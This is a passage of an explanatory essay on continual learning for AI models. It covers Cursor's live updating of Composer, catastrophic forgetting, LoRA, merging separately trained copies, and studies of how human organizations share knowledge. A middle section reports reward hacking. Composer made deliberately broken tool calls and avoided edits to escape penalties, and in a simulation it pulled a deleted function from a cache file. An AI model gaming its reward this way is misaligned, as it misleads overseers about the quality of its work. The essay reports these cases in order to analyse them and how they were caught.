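These results show that ordinary use can improve a commercial model and that the developer can pass the improvement to every user within hours, but not that the improvements compound. If Composer's edits had survived 2.28% more often after every five-hour cycle, their survival rate would have more than doubled in a week. The reported gain is therefore almost certainly the total from many cycles, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many.

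Compounding would mean that each round of learning made the next more productive. To detect it, Cursor would have to compare a long series of checkpoints with one frozen version and see whether the gains grew, held steady or shrank. There is some reason to expect them to shrink on any one measure, because once Tab has learned when not to make a suggestion, it can't learn that again, and the share of edits that users keep can't exceed 100%. A model might keep improving by moving to new kinds of work, as Patel expects, but Cursor's figures aren't evidence for or against that.

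### How Composer gamed its reward

A model trained on rewards learns whatever earns them, which may not be what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left examples with broken calls out of the training data. Composer then began making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. The update formula suggests how this could have happened without a plan. On difficult tasks, most of Composer's actions received a negative reward, so training made them less likely. Broken calls weren't penalized because they weren't in the data. Since the probabilities have to add up to one, broken calls became more common as other actions became rarer. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative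 examples.

In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. That is good behavior when the request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question a worse choice than editing. The share of responses containing edits began to fall, and would have kept falling steeply without a correction. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilize the share of edits.

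In both cases, Composer had found an option that carried no penalty. Tab has one too, since showing no suggestion earns zero reward, but Cursor included it deliberately and chose the point at which it should become the better option.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Composer 2.5, for instance, was supposed to rebuild deleted features in simulated programming tasks, and once recovered the details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Real users, however, want their work done and will complain if it isn't. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

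That argument depends mostly on its "if". Users would notice a coding agent that hardly ever wrote code, but their complaints affect training only through the same reward that the model is exploiting. Both of Composer's tricks ended because engineers changed the reward. They were also easy to recognize once somebody looked, since a broken tool call is obvious and the number of edits is easy to plot. A model that learned to write code that looked convincing for a week and failed in a month would be much harder to catch, because users would keep the edits and the reward would go up.

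### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

The update formula uses only the latest examples. If this week's users mostly write Python, training adjusts the weights to suit Python. Some of those weights also help the model with the forty-year-old Cobol in a bank's payment system, and because the formula includes no Cobol examples, the model can get worse at it. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

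Human brains forget more gradually than artificial networks. One explanation is that brains learn in two places. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Artificial networks usually spread everything they learn across one set of weights.

The most direct remedy is to mix old material with the new, so that each update also rewards the model for what it could already do. This works, but the developer has to keep the old material and use more computing power to train on it again.

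Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the two new tables contain 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. The developer can remove the addition and get the old model back exactly. But a small addition can only hold a small lesson. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, and observes that it would take an unwieldy number of them to make a motorcycle repair manual.

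Google Research has tried changing the design of the network. Its Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model. The memory network updates its weights during use whenever it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, somewhat like the hippocampus and neocortex. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks.

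But HOPE had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5, the open model on which Cursor built Composer 2, has a trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the new design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less." Google also didn't test whether HOPE could pick up new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

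Cursor's live loop is in some ways better evidence from 2026, because it updated a commercial model repeatedly and kept it useful. Cursor limits the damage by testing every checkpoint for lost abilities before release. The updates may also disrupt the model fairly little, since few weights changed at each step of Composer 2's training, although a small change in the wrong place can still do harm.

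Cursor also has an easier problem than a general AI company. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, and wants to fill all of it with software engineering inside Cursor. If Composer gets worse at poetry or tax law, its users may never notice. In Patel's scenario, one model learns every job in the economy, so it would have to keep its accounting skills even after a week of unusually heavy legal work.

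### Learning between generations

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the current model unchanged and using stored records of what deployed copies did to help train the next one. If a million copies each worked for a week, they would produce about 19,000 years of recorded experience. A successor could learn from it a few months later, even though no single copy would have learned anything lasting on the job.

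This route makes forgetting easier to manage because the developer can mix the new records with the rest of the training data. It also lets the developer reuse lessons after switching to a different set of weights. Cursor started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, so the weight changes that users had produced in Composer 1.5 did not carry over, but the records of those users' sessions could still be useful.

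The clearest example is Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers and agents work together. Cursor reports that the model completes tasks in less than half as many steps as comparable models. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the Cursor data contributed, because Grok 4.5 was also trained on research papers and other technical material, and with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Cursor does not report how a version trained without the Cursor data performed.

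A model that learns to imitate records of its predecessor's work will also imitate the mistakes in them, and if it becomes more confident in those mistakes, its own sessions will pass them on to the next generation. The records are most useful when something outside the model has checked the work, such as a test that failed or an engineer who deleted the agent's code. Software provides many such checks, but a record of a copy advising someone on a career change may end with the user saying thank you, which is poor evidence that the advice was good.

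### What the leading labs did by December 2026

Most of the public evidence about the largest labs comes from forms that the European Union requires. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, disclose whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their products and models.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists user interactions among the training data. The company may train on feedback that users send, on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and on its own employees' use of unreleased models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) marks "no" for interactions with the model itself but "yes" for interactions with the company's other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. This is most likely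 because GPT-5.5 had no users before its release, so the records came from people using earlier models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists users' interactions among the training data, subject to their privacy settings.

So by 2026 all three companies were using records of everyday use to train later models. The forms don't show how much difference the records made. They also don't require developers to disclose how soon a lesson reaches users, though they contain some clues. OpenAI's newest data for GPT-5.5 dated from February 2026, about two months before the model came out on April 23. Some of Anthropic's data for Opus 5 came from July 2026, the month the model was released, but the company doesn't say whether that data included any user sessions.

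The forms also contain little useful information. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by a research lab in Dublin, gave the forms for Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 a D+ for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. The reviewers found 80 summaries in all, and listed another 46 models that seemed to need one but for which they could find none.

Neither the forms nor Google's model card describes a general model whose weights change every few hours in response to use. Early in 2026, Transformer reported that leading labs froze their models' weights at deployment. Around the same time, Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to xAI's Grok 4.2. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a vendor's blog post, interprets this as a sign that xAI was learning continuously from users, but a company could also release weekly updates by training on its own tasks.

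Cursor remains the best-documented case of rapid updating, but the public record is incomplete. The May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 describes training in detail but doesn't mention the live loop. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November.

Contracts keep much of the most useful experience out of the common pool. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users choose whether to share their chats and coding sessions for training, and lets the company keep shared sessions for five years, long enough to train several generations of models. The change covered personal accounts, but not business plans or companies that build Claude into their own software. If a hobbyist who has agreed to share finds the dropped connection on a personal plan, the session may help train a future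 Claude. The shipping company's session on a business plan would stay out unless the company had agreed otherwise.

Businesses may prefer to keep what their copies learn to themselves. In November 2026 Microsoft added tools to Foundry, its platform for building AI agents, that let a customer's experts rate and comment on what agents did and use the feedback for further improvements. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that customers can also use reinforcement learning to adapt some models to their own data. Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. The shipping company could then have a model that learned from its own engineers, but other firms' copies would not benefit unless the developer could combine the separately trained weights.

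## Can separately trained copies be merged into one model?

Merging would let the shipping company keep its sessions private and still share what its copy had learned, because the developer would receive only the changed weights. Cursor's live training uses all the users' sessions to train one set of weights from the start, whereas copies that will be merged may train separately for weeks before anyone combines them.

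### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that combining weights gives digital minds a fundamental advantage over brains. He reached this view at Google, while studying whether language models could run on low-power analog hardware. What an analog machine learns depends on the quirks of its hardware, and Hinton thinks the same is true of brains. Your neurons work and connect slightly differently from mine, so a full list of your connection strengths would be no use to me. I would have to learn from you by imitating what you say and do. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes him calling this "a long, painful process" when the subject is quantum mechanics.

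Two digital copies of a network have the same connections. If one copy reads a web page and raises a connection from 2.4 to 2.5, the other can make the same change and it will mean the same thing. As Hinton describes it, thousands of copies can therefore study thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes. In *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024), he compares the copies to a lecture audience. If people could do this, everyone in the room could take a different course and afterwards know what all the others had learned.

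In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton compared how fast people and copies of a model share information. He said a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits, and people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. Copies of a model can average a trillion weights, and he estimated that they share trillions of bits a second, which makes them "billions of times better than us at sharing information".

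The arithmetic is right, but it compares the size of the messages and not how much the receiver learns from them. The copies start out identical, so most of a trillion-number message may repeat what the receiver already has, which is why Cursor could send only the differences. Even the numbers that do change may contain little new information. If a user's only feedback on a session is a yes or a no, that feedback adds at most one bit, however many weights the training then adjusts. A thousand such answers add at most a thousand bits, or about ten of Hinton's sentences. (A model that trains on the text of the sessions can learn more than that.)

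A sentence containing only 100 bits of information can be very useful to a copy that already has the background to understand it. For example, a copy that knows what a library and a connection are can save an hour if another copy warns it that a particular library drops idle connections after ten minutes.

So the factor of billions doesn't measure knowledge. Hinton's argument is more persuasive about skills that can't be conveyed in a written note, such as the breath control of Patel's saxophone players. But copies can share such a skill through their weights only if combining the weights preserves it, which depends a good deal on how they combine them. Hinton spoke of averaging gradients in 2024 and of averaging weights in 2025. The two methods are equivalent only if the copies combine their results after every training step.

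### Averaging after one step and after many

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how much the model's error would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves each weight the opposite way. If K copies each compute a gradient on the same number of examples, and the developer averages the results, the update is

θ_new = θ − α · (1/K) · Σ ∇L_k(θ)

θ stands for the weights and α for the learning rate, as in Cursor's formula. L_k(θ) is the average error on copy k's examples, and the sign is negative because this training lowers an error instead of raising a reward.

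If two copies each compute an average gradient over their own 100 examples, starting from the same weights, the average of those two gradients is the average over all 200 examples. The resulting update is the same as a single machine would make with a batch of 200, apart from rounding. Developers already train large models this way inside data centers, and Hinton says this is why GPT-4 and Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person.

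Copies at work for different customers can't easily stop after every step to exchange a trillion numbers. Federated averaging, which dates from 2017, lets each copy take many steps on its own data first. The developer then computes

θ_new = Σ (n_k / n) · θ_k

where θ_k is copy k's weights after its own training, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all copies. Every copy then starts again from θ_new. If each copy takes only one step between rounds, this is gradient averaging again. If it takes more, the match with a single large batch breaks down. Copy A's second step corrects the errors of A's weights, and by then B's weights are different.

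A model with a single weight, w, shows how much this can matter. Suppose copy A's error is (w − 2)² and copy B's is 9w². A does best at w = 2 and B at w = 0, but moving w the same distance from its best value adds nine times as much error for B. If the copies start at w = 0, where their total error is 4, and are averaged after every small step, they reach w = 0.2 and a total error of 3.6. If they instead finish training before they are averaged, A reaches 2 and B stays at 0. The merged model then has w = 1 and a total error of 10, which is worse than where they started. This happens because the final weights don't include how quickly each copy's error grows as w changes.

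### When lessons add up and when they cancel

Developers can also add the copies' changes instead of averaging them. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, give the formula for this method, known as task arithmetic:

θ_new = θ + λ · Σ τ_k, where τ_k = θ_k − θ

Each τ_k is the difference between copy k's weights and the original weights, and λ is a scaling factor that the developer chooses by testing. If λ is 1/K, the result is a plain average of the copies' weights. If λ is 1, the merge adds every copy's change in full.

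In a simple example, a model has two weights, both starting at 0. Training on shipping software moves copy A's weights to (2, 0), and training on hospital software moves copy B's to (0, 2). Averaging the copies' weights gives (1, 1), which keeps only half of each change, while adding both changes to the starting weights gives (2, 2), which keeps them in full.

Adding is not always better, though. If both copies had learned the same lesson and moved to (2, 0), averaging would correctly give (2, 0), while adding would give (4, 0), which is twice too far. If all 500 firms have learned about the dropped connection, adding makes the change 500 times too large. If only one has, averaging shrinks its lesson to a five-hundredth. Hinton, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, described averaging as "Very democratic". That is a fair description, but giving every copy equal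 weight is a problem when one has learned something the others haven't.

The lessons can also conflict. Suppose A's lesson requires a change of +2 in a weight and B's requires −2 in the same weight, perhaps because A's users want a comment on every line of code and B's users want none. Averaging and adding both give 0, so both lessons are lost whatever the value of λ. Training one model on both firms' work might avoid this, because the model would be trained on both demands at once and could learn to use a second weight to tell the two firms' code apart. Merging can't find such a solution because it happens after the copies have finished learning.

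Researchers designed several methods between 2022 and 2024 to reduce these problems. TIES, which is still widely used, drops the smallest changes, picks the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the examples above, it would correctly give (2, 2) for two different lessons and (2, 0) for a shared one. But if A needed +3 and B needed −2 in the same weight, TIES would keep A's change and discard B's.

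LoRA adapters (the small trained additions BA) have a further trap. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) explains that one has to average the products BA and not the tables B and A separately. With two adapters in equal shares, averaging the tables first gives

¼B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ¼(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each lesson then counts for a quarter instead of a half. The last two products each combine a table from one adapter with a table from the other, and neither training run produced those combinations.

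### How much survives a merge

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) got a result very close to the two-weight example. For each of three small Qwen 3.5 models, they trained five adapters, one each for math, programming, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety, and then merged the five. The table shows scores for the 2-billion-weight model. Each specialist's score is for its own subject, and the average leaves out safety, which they measured separately.

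| Model | Math (%) | Average of four subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.8 | 33.2 |
| Separate specialists | 52.9 | 42.2 |
| Merged by averaging | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| Merged by scaled adding | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Merged by TIES | 28.6 | 36.5 |

The specialists gained 9 points on average over the original model. Averaging kept 0.3 of those points, and scaled adding kept 6.4. (The paper also reports averages of about 44% for two methods, which is higher than the specialists' score. Those figures take each subject's best result from merges of adapters with different training times, so no one merged model achieved them.)

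Averaging worked much better when the copies had trained separately for less time. With a quarter of the usual training, the averaged 2-billion-weight model scored 43.6% in math, compared with 23.5% after the full amount. When the adapters trained for five times the usual amount, averaging lost between 14 and 23 points overall, depending on the size of the model. Kozodoi and colleagues also measured the error at points on a straight line between pairs of adapters. The error peaked in the middle, and the peak grew as the adapters trained longer. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found a similar effect in image models, where longer training raised the specialists' own accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0% but lowered the accuracy of most merged models by about 3%.

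TIES was an exception in Kozodoi and colleagues' tests. It did better when the adapters had trained past their best point, possibly because it removes much of the noise that the extra training adds. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* found that TIES got worse with extra training, so the effect may depend on the type of model and how it was trained.

Merging can also weaken safety training. On a test of harmful requests, averaged versions of the 4-billion-weight model refused at most 25.5%, however long the adapters had trained, while TIES versions refused up to 68.5%. Only one of the five adapters had learned to refuse, so averaging dilutes refusal as it does any skill that only one adapter has learned.

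Other small-scale experiments show losses of varying size. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) merged adapters for two tasks and kept about 93% of the specialists' accuracy with each method it used. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters for an 8-billion-weight Llama model one after another. The model's score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school math problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming. Halving the changes brought math back to 70.5%, but programming only to 56.1%. When the paper's search could set each adapter's strength separately, it got the best math results by subtracting half of the math adapter, so an adapter's label is a poor guide to its effect in a merge.

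LoRA may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) argues that adapters are harder to merge than fully retrained models because each adapter has to fit what it learns into a few directions, and different tasks tend to compete for the same ones. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) limits how far an adapter can change the most important directions in the original model. After a TIES merge, adapters trained this way lost 4.7 points on average, compared with 13.8 for ordinary adapters. A developer that planned to pool its customers' adapters could require a similar limit from the start.

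### Larger models and joint training

The largest of these studies is more favorable to merging. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, evaluated 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They trained nine specialists for each size of model and merged them in different combinations. For a model of a given size, the average error after merging k specialists closely followed

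L(k) = L_∞ + A / (k + b)

where L_∞ is the error that merging approaches but never gets below, A is the amount that merging can remove, and b is a small correction. With 32 billion weights, the error fell from 0.493 with one specialist to 0.430 with all nine, and larger models had lower errors at every k. The choice of method also mattered less for them. By the time Wang and colleagues had merged eight specialists at this size, the methods differed by no more than about 2%.

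But these specialists were unusually alike. Five of the nine subjects were branches of mathematics, and the others were programming, physics, chemistry and biology. All of the specialists trained on worked solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1, so they probably learned much the same style of reasoning, and averaging preserves whatever the copies have in common. Wang and colleagues' theory supports this reading. As k grows, the merged change approaches the average of all the specialists' changes, and L_∞ is the error at that average. Merging more copies gives a steadier estimate of that average, but doesn't recover a lesson that only one copy learned.

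They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is not the same as how well they complete tasks. The benchmark scores of two Llama models rose until about three specialists had been merged in, then leveled off.

A developer with access to everyone's data could train one model on all of it, which usually works better than merging. He et al. tested eight merging methods on Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, using five specialists per model. Joint training worked better on the trained subjects when those subjects were fairly balanced and didn't conflict, although merged models often kept more of their general ability. In *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026), five separately trained adapters did worse than one jointly trained adapter, whichever of three methods was used to merge them. The joint adapter used the paper's own technique for reducing conflicts, so the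 comparison somewhat favors it. Wang et al. found that merging came close to joint training and needed almost no extra computing time once the specialists existed.

Merging is therefore most useful when joint training isn't possible. A hospital that can't release its patients' records might still be able to release weight changes, and it may accept some loss of quality to do so.

### Merging the work of strangers

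Most of these experiments use specialists that one team trained in the same way, but customers' copies would be much more varied. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) came closest to this situation in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. They collected 958 adapters that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, all for the same 8-billion-weight Llama model. For each of 62 tasks, they used 100 examples to choose adapters and decide how strongly each one should count.

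The merged models improved on the original, but were not much better than a single new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. When the merge included the new adapter, choosing the others at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. Liu and colleagues also replaced the users' adapters with ones full of random numbers, and performance stayed about the same. They suspect that mixing in other adapters helped mainly by stopping the new one from fitting its few examples too closely.

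This is a good test of Hinton's comparison. A random adapter contains millions of numbers but no knowledge, and in these merges it was about as useful as an adapter trained on real data. Knowledge did transfer when Liu and colleagues trained adapters on tasks closely related to the target. The shipping company might therefore gain from another logistics firm's adapter, but probably not from 900 adapters for unrelated work.

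Agents trained by reinforcement learning are the closest match to copies that learn on the job. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) reports that this training changes relatively few weights, in a different pattern for each agent, so standard merging methods dilute the lessons much as averaging turned (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (1, 1). A method designed for such changes produced one agent that outperformed every specialist in that specialist's own area. This is the most encouraging result for pooling, because the merged agent kept the lessons and also gained from combining them. The paper also cites an industrial system, UI-TARS2, whose developers train separate specialist agents and merge them into a general one.

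Merging can still break an agent in ways that a short test would miss. *ARM* (2026) found that it can destroy behavior that agents rely on over many turns of a task, and repaired some of the damage by copying a small number of neurons from the specialists. The method requires all the agents to have the same architecture, and Hinton's argument likewise applies to copies of one network. A developer that moves to a new design can't average the old copies' weights into the new model.

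### What it costs to keep the copies separate

A developer could avoid these losses by giving each customer a model with its own weights and never merging them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2026) argued that this would be expensive for most customers. To produce each word fragment, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Reading them takes about as long for one session as for many, so developers process many sessions together in a batch and spread the cost of chip time across them.

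Patel roughly estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it processes more than 2,400 sequences at once. The number is so high partly because the model is sparse, meaning that each word fragment uses only some of the weights, so it takes many sequences to make full use of them all. A person running a private set of weights on one sequence at a time might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same output.

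When everyone uses the same weights, the developer can batch sessions from thousands of customers together. If the shipping company had its own weights, it would have to fill each batch with its own sessions. A large bank with many thousands of employees and agents might manage this, but a firm with fifty engineers would not.

Patel notes that the problem arises only if a company's knowledge requires changes to the full set of weights. If a LoRA adapter is enough, all the customers can share the large model, and the system adds each customer's small adapter as needed. A developer could also pool adapters without permanently merging them. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that selects up to 20 adapters for each request and gives the most relevant ones the most influence, much as shared memory retrieves notes for a task. Most of the pairs it selected were compatible, with about 16%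 pulling in opposing directions.

But if learning a whole job takes more than an adapter can hold, large companies could afford private models that learn from their own staff. Small companies would have a strong financial reason to use the merged model, even if it were worse at their particular work.

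## How well do human organizations pool what their members learn?

People can't average the connections in their brains, so a human organization has to spread knowledge through training, manuals, equipment and conversation. Sometimes this works almost as well as copying a file. At one car plant, workers on a new shift made fewer mistakes from the start than colleagues who had been building the same car for seven weeks. At many other firms, knowledge doesn't spread from one office to another, even when the company badly wants it to.

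### Learning curves

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed that plant for a year, starting just after its owner redesigned the car and reorganized the assembly line. They had records of several hundred operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars. When production began in earnest, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10.

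Economists call this pattern of fast and then slowing improvement a learning curve, and usually describe it with a power law:

D = A · E^β

Here D is the number of defects per car, E is experience (the number of cars built so far), A is a constant, and β is the learning rate, which is negative because defects fall as experience grows. At this plant β was about −0.3, so defects fell by about 19% each time experience doubled and by half each time it grew tenfold, whether from 100 cars to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000.

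Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organization, not in its workers' heads. The new shift's workers had trained by watching the existing shift for one week, yet their defect rate was lower from the start and stayed 5 to 10% lower on average. Absences among experienced workers also made little difference to quality. One reason may be that a fifth of the assembly stations caused more than 80% of the defects. Once someone had fixed a bad station, whoever worked there next would benefit without having to learn anything.

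The plant could pass a job to new people almost at once, but it had to relearn a good deal when the same people built a slightly different car. Seventeen weeks into production, it began building a second model on the same platform. That model started with far more defects than the first model then had, and took four weeks to catch up. A third model never caught up, and still averaged about 16 defects per car in its last twelve weeks, compared with about 8 for the other two.

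### Organizational forgetting

Organizations also lose what they have learned, as people leave and routines fall out of use. To measure this, Levitt and colleagues let experience shrink a little each week:

E_t = δ(E_{t−1} + q_{t−1})

In this equation q_{t−1} is the number of cars built in the previous week, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one week to the next. With no forgetting, δ would be 1. They estimated it at 0.965 from weekly data and 0.927 from daily data, but allowing for forgetting hardly improved the equation's fit.

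Estimates from other industries vary widely. According to the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that shipyards lost 15 to 25% of their knowledge a month. Peter Thompson later controlled for other factors and lowered the estimate to 3 to 6%. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance* examines 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and finds that 13 to 16% of the gains disappeared each year.

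| Setting | Estimated loss | Share left after a year with nothing to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, 1990 estimate | 15–25% a month | 3–14% |
| Shipyards, revised estimate | 3–6% a month | 48–69% |
| Car plant | 3.5–7.3% a week | 2–16% |
| Car-parts suppliers | 13–16% a year | 84–87% |

The car plant appears to have lost far more than the suppliers mostly because the studies measured different things. The plant's figure is for experience, and the suppliers' is for gains in quality. Under the power law, defects at a plant that kept only 2 to 16% of its experience would rise from 10 per car to between 17 and 33, still well below the original 70. The plant would have lost roughly 12 to 38% of its gains in quality, a range that overlaps with the estimate for the suppliers.

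Some organizations lose very little of what they have learned. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of strikes at the makers of two airliners, the MD-80 and the L-1011. Costs rose slightly around each strike, then quickly returned to normal. Managers had taken the strikers' places on the production line, and the economists who did the study argue that a company forgets less when its managers know how production works.

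A saved checkpoint has an advantage over a human organization because it doesn't lose knowledge over time or when employees leave. If retraining damages an old skill, the developer can go back to the earlier checkpoint, but then loses whatever the model learned in retraining.

### Why good practice gets stuck

In a well-known study, *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) collected a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. The stores belonged to the same chain but were owned by ten different franchisees. The cost of making a pizza fell significantly as stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind the savings faded quickly. That knowledge spread between stores with the same owner, but not between those with different owners.

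When one store finds a better way of working, a franchisee who owns four can tell the other three managers and profit at all four stores. But nobody has much reason to tell another franchisee's stores, even if they are just as close. Copies of an AI model working for different customers are in a similar position. Even if the copies are identical, a contract that keeps a shipping company's sessions out of the common pool limits how far their learning spreads, as separate ownership does among franchisees.

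But having one owner doesn't guarantee that knowledge will spread. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) reports often finding that one unit of a company performed twice as well as an otherwise comparable one. To find out why better methods didn't spread, Szulanski studied 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices within eight large companies, including Chevron, AT&T Paradyne and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to cost accounting methods, and all required several people to work together. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it, and a third party who had seen the transfer, and received 271 replies.

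Szulanski weighted each possible barrier to transferring a practice by how closely it was associated with trouble. The largest weight was 0.53, for recipients who lacked the background to understand and use the new practice. Next came uncertainty about why the practice worked (0.34) and a distant or difficult relationship between the two units (0.33). Managers usually blame such failures on motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or people's rejection of anything they didn't invent, but the recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18, and the source's only 0.05.

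The study probably understates how much motivation matters. Szulanski chose companies that were already trying hard to spread good practice, and acknowledges that abandoned transfers were hard to find. A manager who refuses to share anything never appears in a survey of transfers. The main analysis also used only 87 of the replies, because many people skipped some questions. The same three barriers ranked highest in a second analysis with 142 replies, but Szulanski warns that the smaller weights may not be reliable.

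A later experiment supports the main conclusion. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) encouraged some staff at a sales firm to ask a randomly chosen colleague for advice in short, structured meetings. The encouraged staff's sales rose by more than 15% on average, and the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Those with a high-performing partner gained most. Other pairs received a bonus for raising their combined sales, but they sold more only while the bonus lasted. Adding the bonus to the meetings achieved little more than the meetings alone. Some staff already had the useful knowledge, and their colleagues had mostly lacked an occasion to ask for it.

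AI copies avoid some of these barriers. Two copies of one checkpoint have the same background, so one can usually understand a note the other writes. They also have no awkward relationship to overcome, and a copy can search a shared store without worrying about looking ignorant.

But not knowing why something worked is as much of a problem for AI copies as for people. A reward doesn't show why it worked, and a note may contain only a guess, which pooling would spread as fast as a fact.

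### Turning a skill into something that can be copied

Human organizations pool knowledge best once they have put it into an object or a text. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs retell the famous case of Matsushita's home bread maker. In 1985, the company's engineers were trying to build the machine, but the dough baked unevenly. They compared X-rays of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded loaves and learned nothing useful. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, then spent months as an apprentice to the head baker of an Osaka hotel, where she noticed and practiced the way he stretched and twisted the dough. After another year of work, she and the engineers built that motion into the machine.

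It took well over a year to transfer one skill from one baker to a machine, but every bread machine the factory made after that had it. Similarly, if the maintainers of the faulty library release a corrected version, every firm that installs it gets the same fix, including firms that never noticed their connections were dropping. Scientific papers also spread knowledge between companies. The researchers who tested TIES merging on new models didn't have to work for its inventors or train under them, because the method was published.

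Manuals are a weaker tool because they only work if people follow them. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* describes a study of master licensees, the firms that build up a franchise chain's network in another country. The average licensee followed about half the steps in the chain's written plan. Networks that followed 33 more steps, or about a tenth of the plan, had 20 more stores after eight years. A licensee that followed the entire plan would have had 163 more stores than the average one. More diligent firms probably both follow the plan more closely and run better businesses, so the plan probably doesn't explain the whole difference. After eight years the benefit faded, and adapting to local customers became more important.

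### How one crew's near miss changed aviation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport nearly hit a mountain. The chart for the approach was ambiguous about how low a plane could safely fly at each stage. The pilots reported the incident through a program United had recently started for anonymous safety reports. The airline warned its other pilots and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. But there was no accepted way to get such a warning to everyone else, according to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996).

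Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, adds that pilots and controllers had misunderstood each other about who was responsible for keeping the plane at a safe height. The FAA had known for several years about confusion over the terms they used.

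| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1974 | A United crew narrowly escapes and reports the problem; United warns its own pilots |
| December 1, 1974 | TWA Flight 514 crashes on the same approach |
| May 1975 | The FAA announces a confidential reporting program for the whole industry |
| August 1975 | NASA agrees to run it |
| November 1975 | Investigators publish their report; the FAA has already ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems |
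| April 1976 | NASA's reporting system begins operating |
| 1997 | Honeywell releases a warning system that uses GPS and a map of the terrain |

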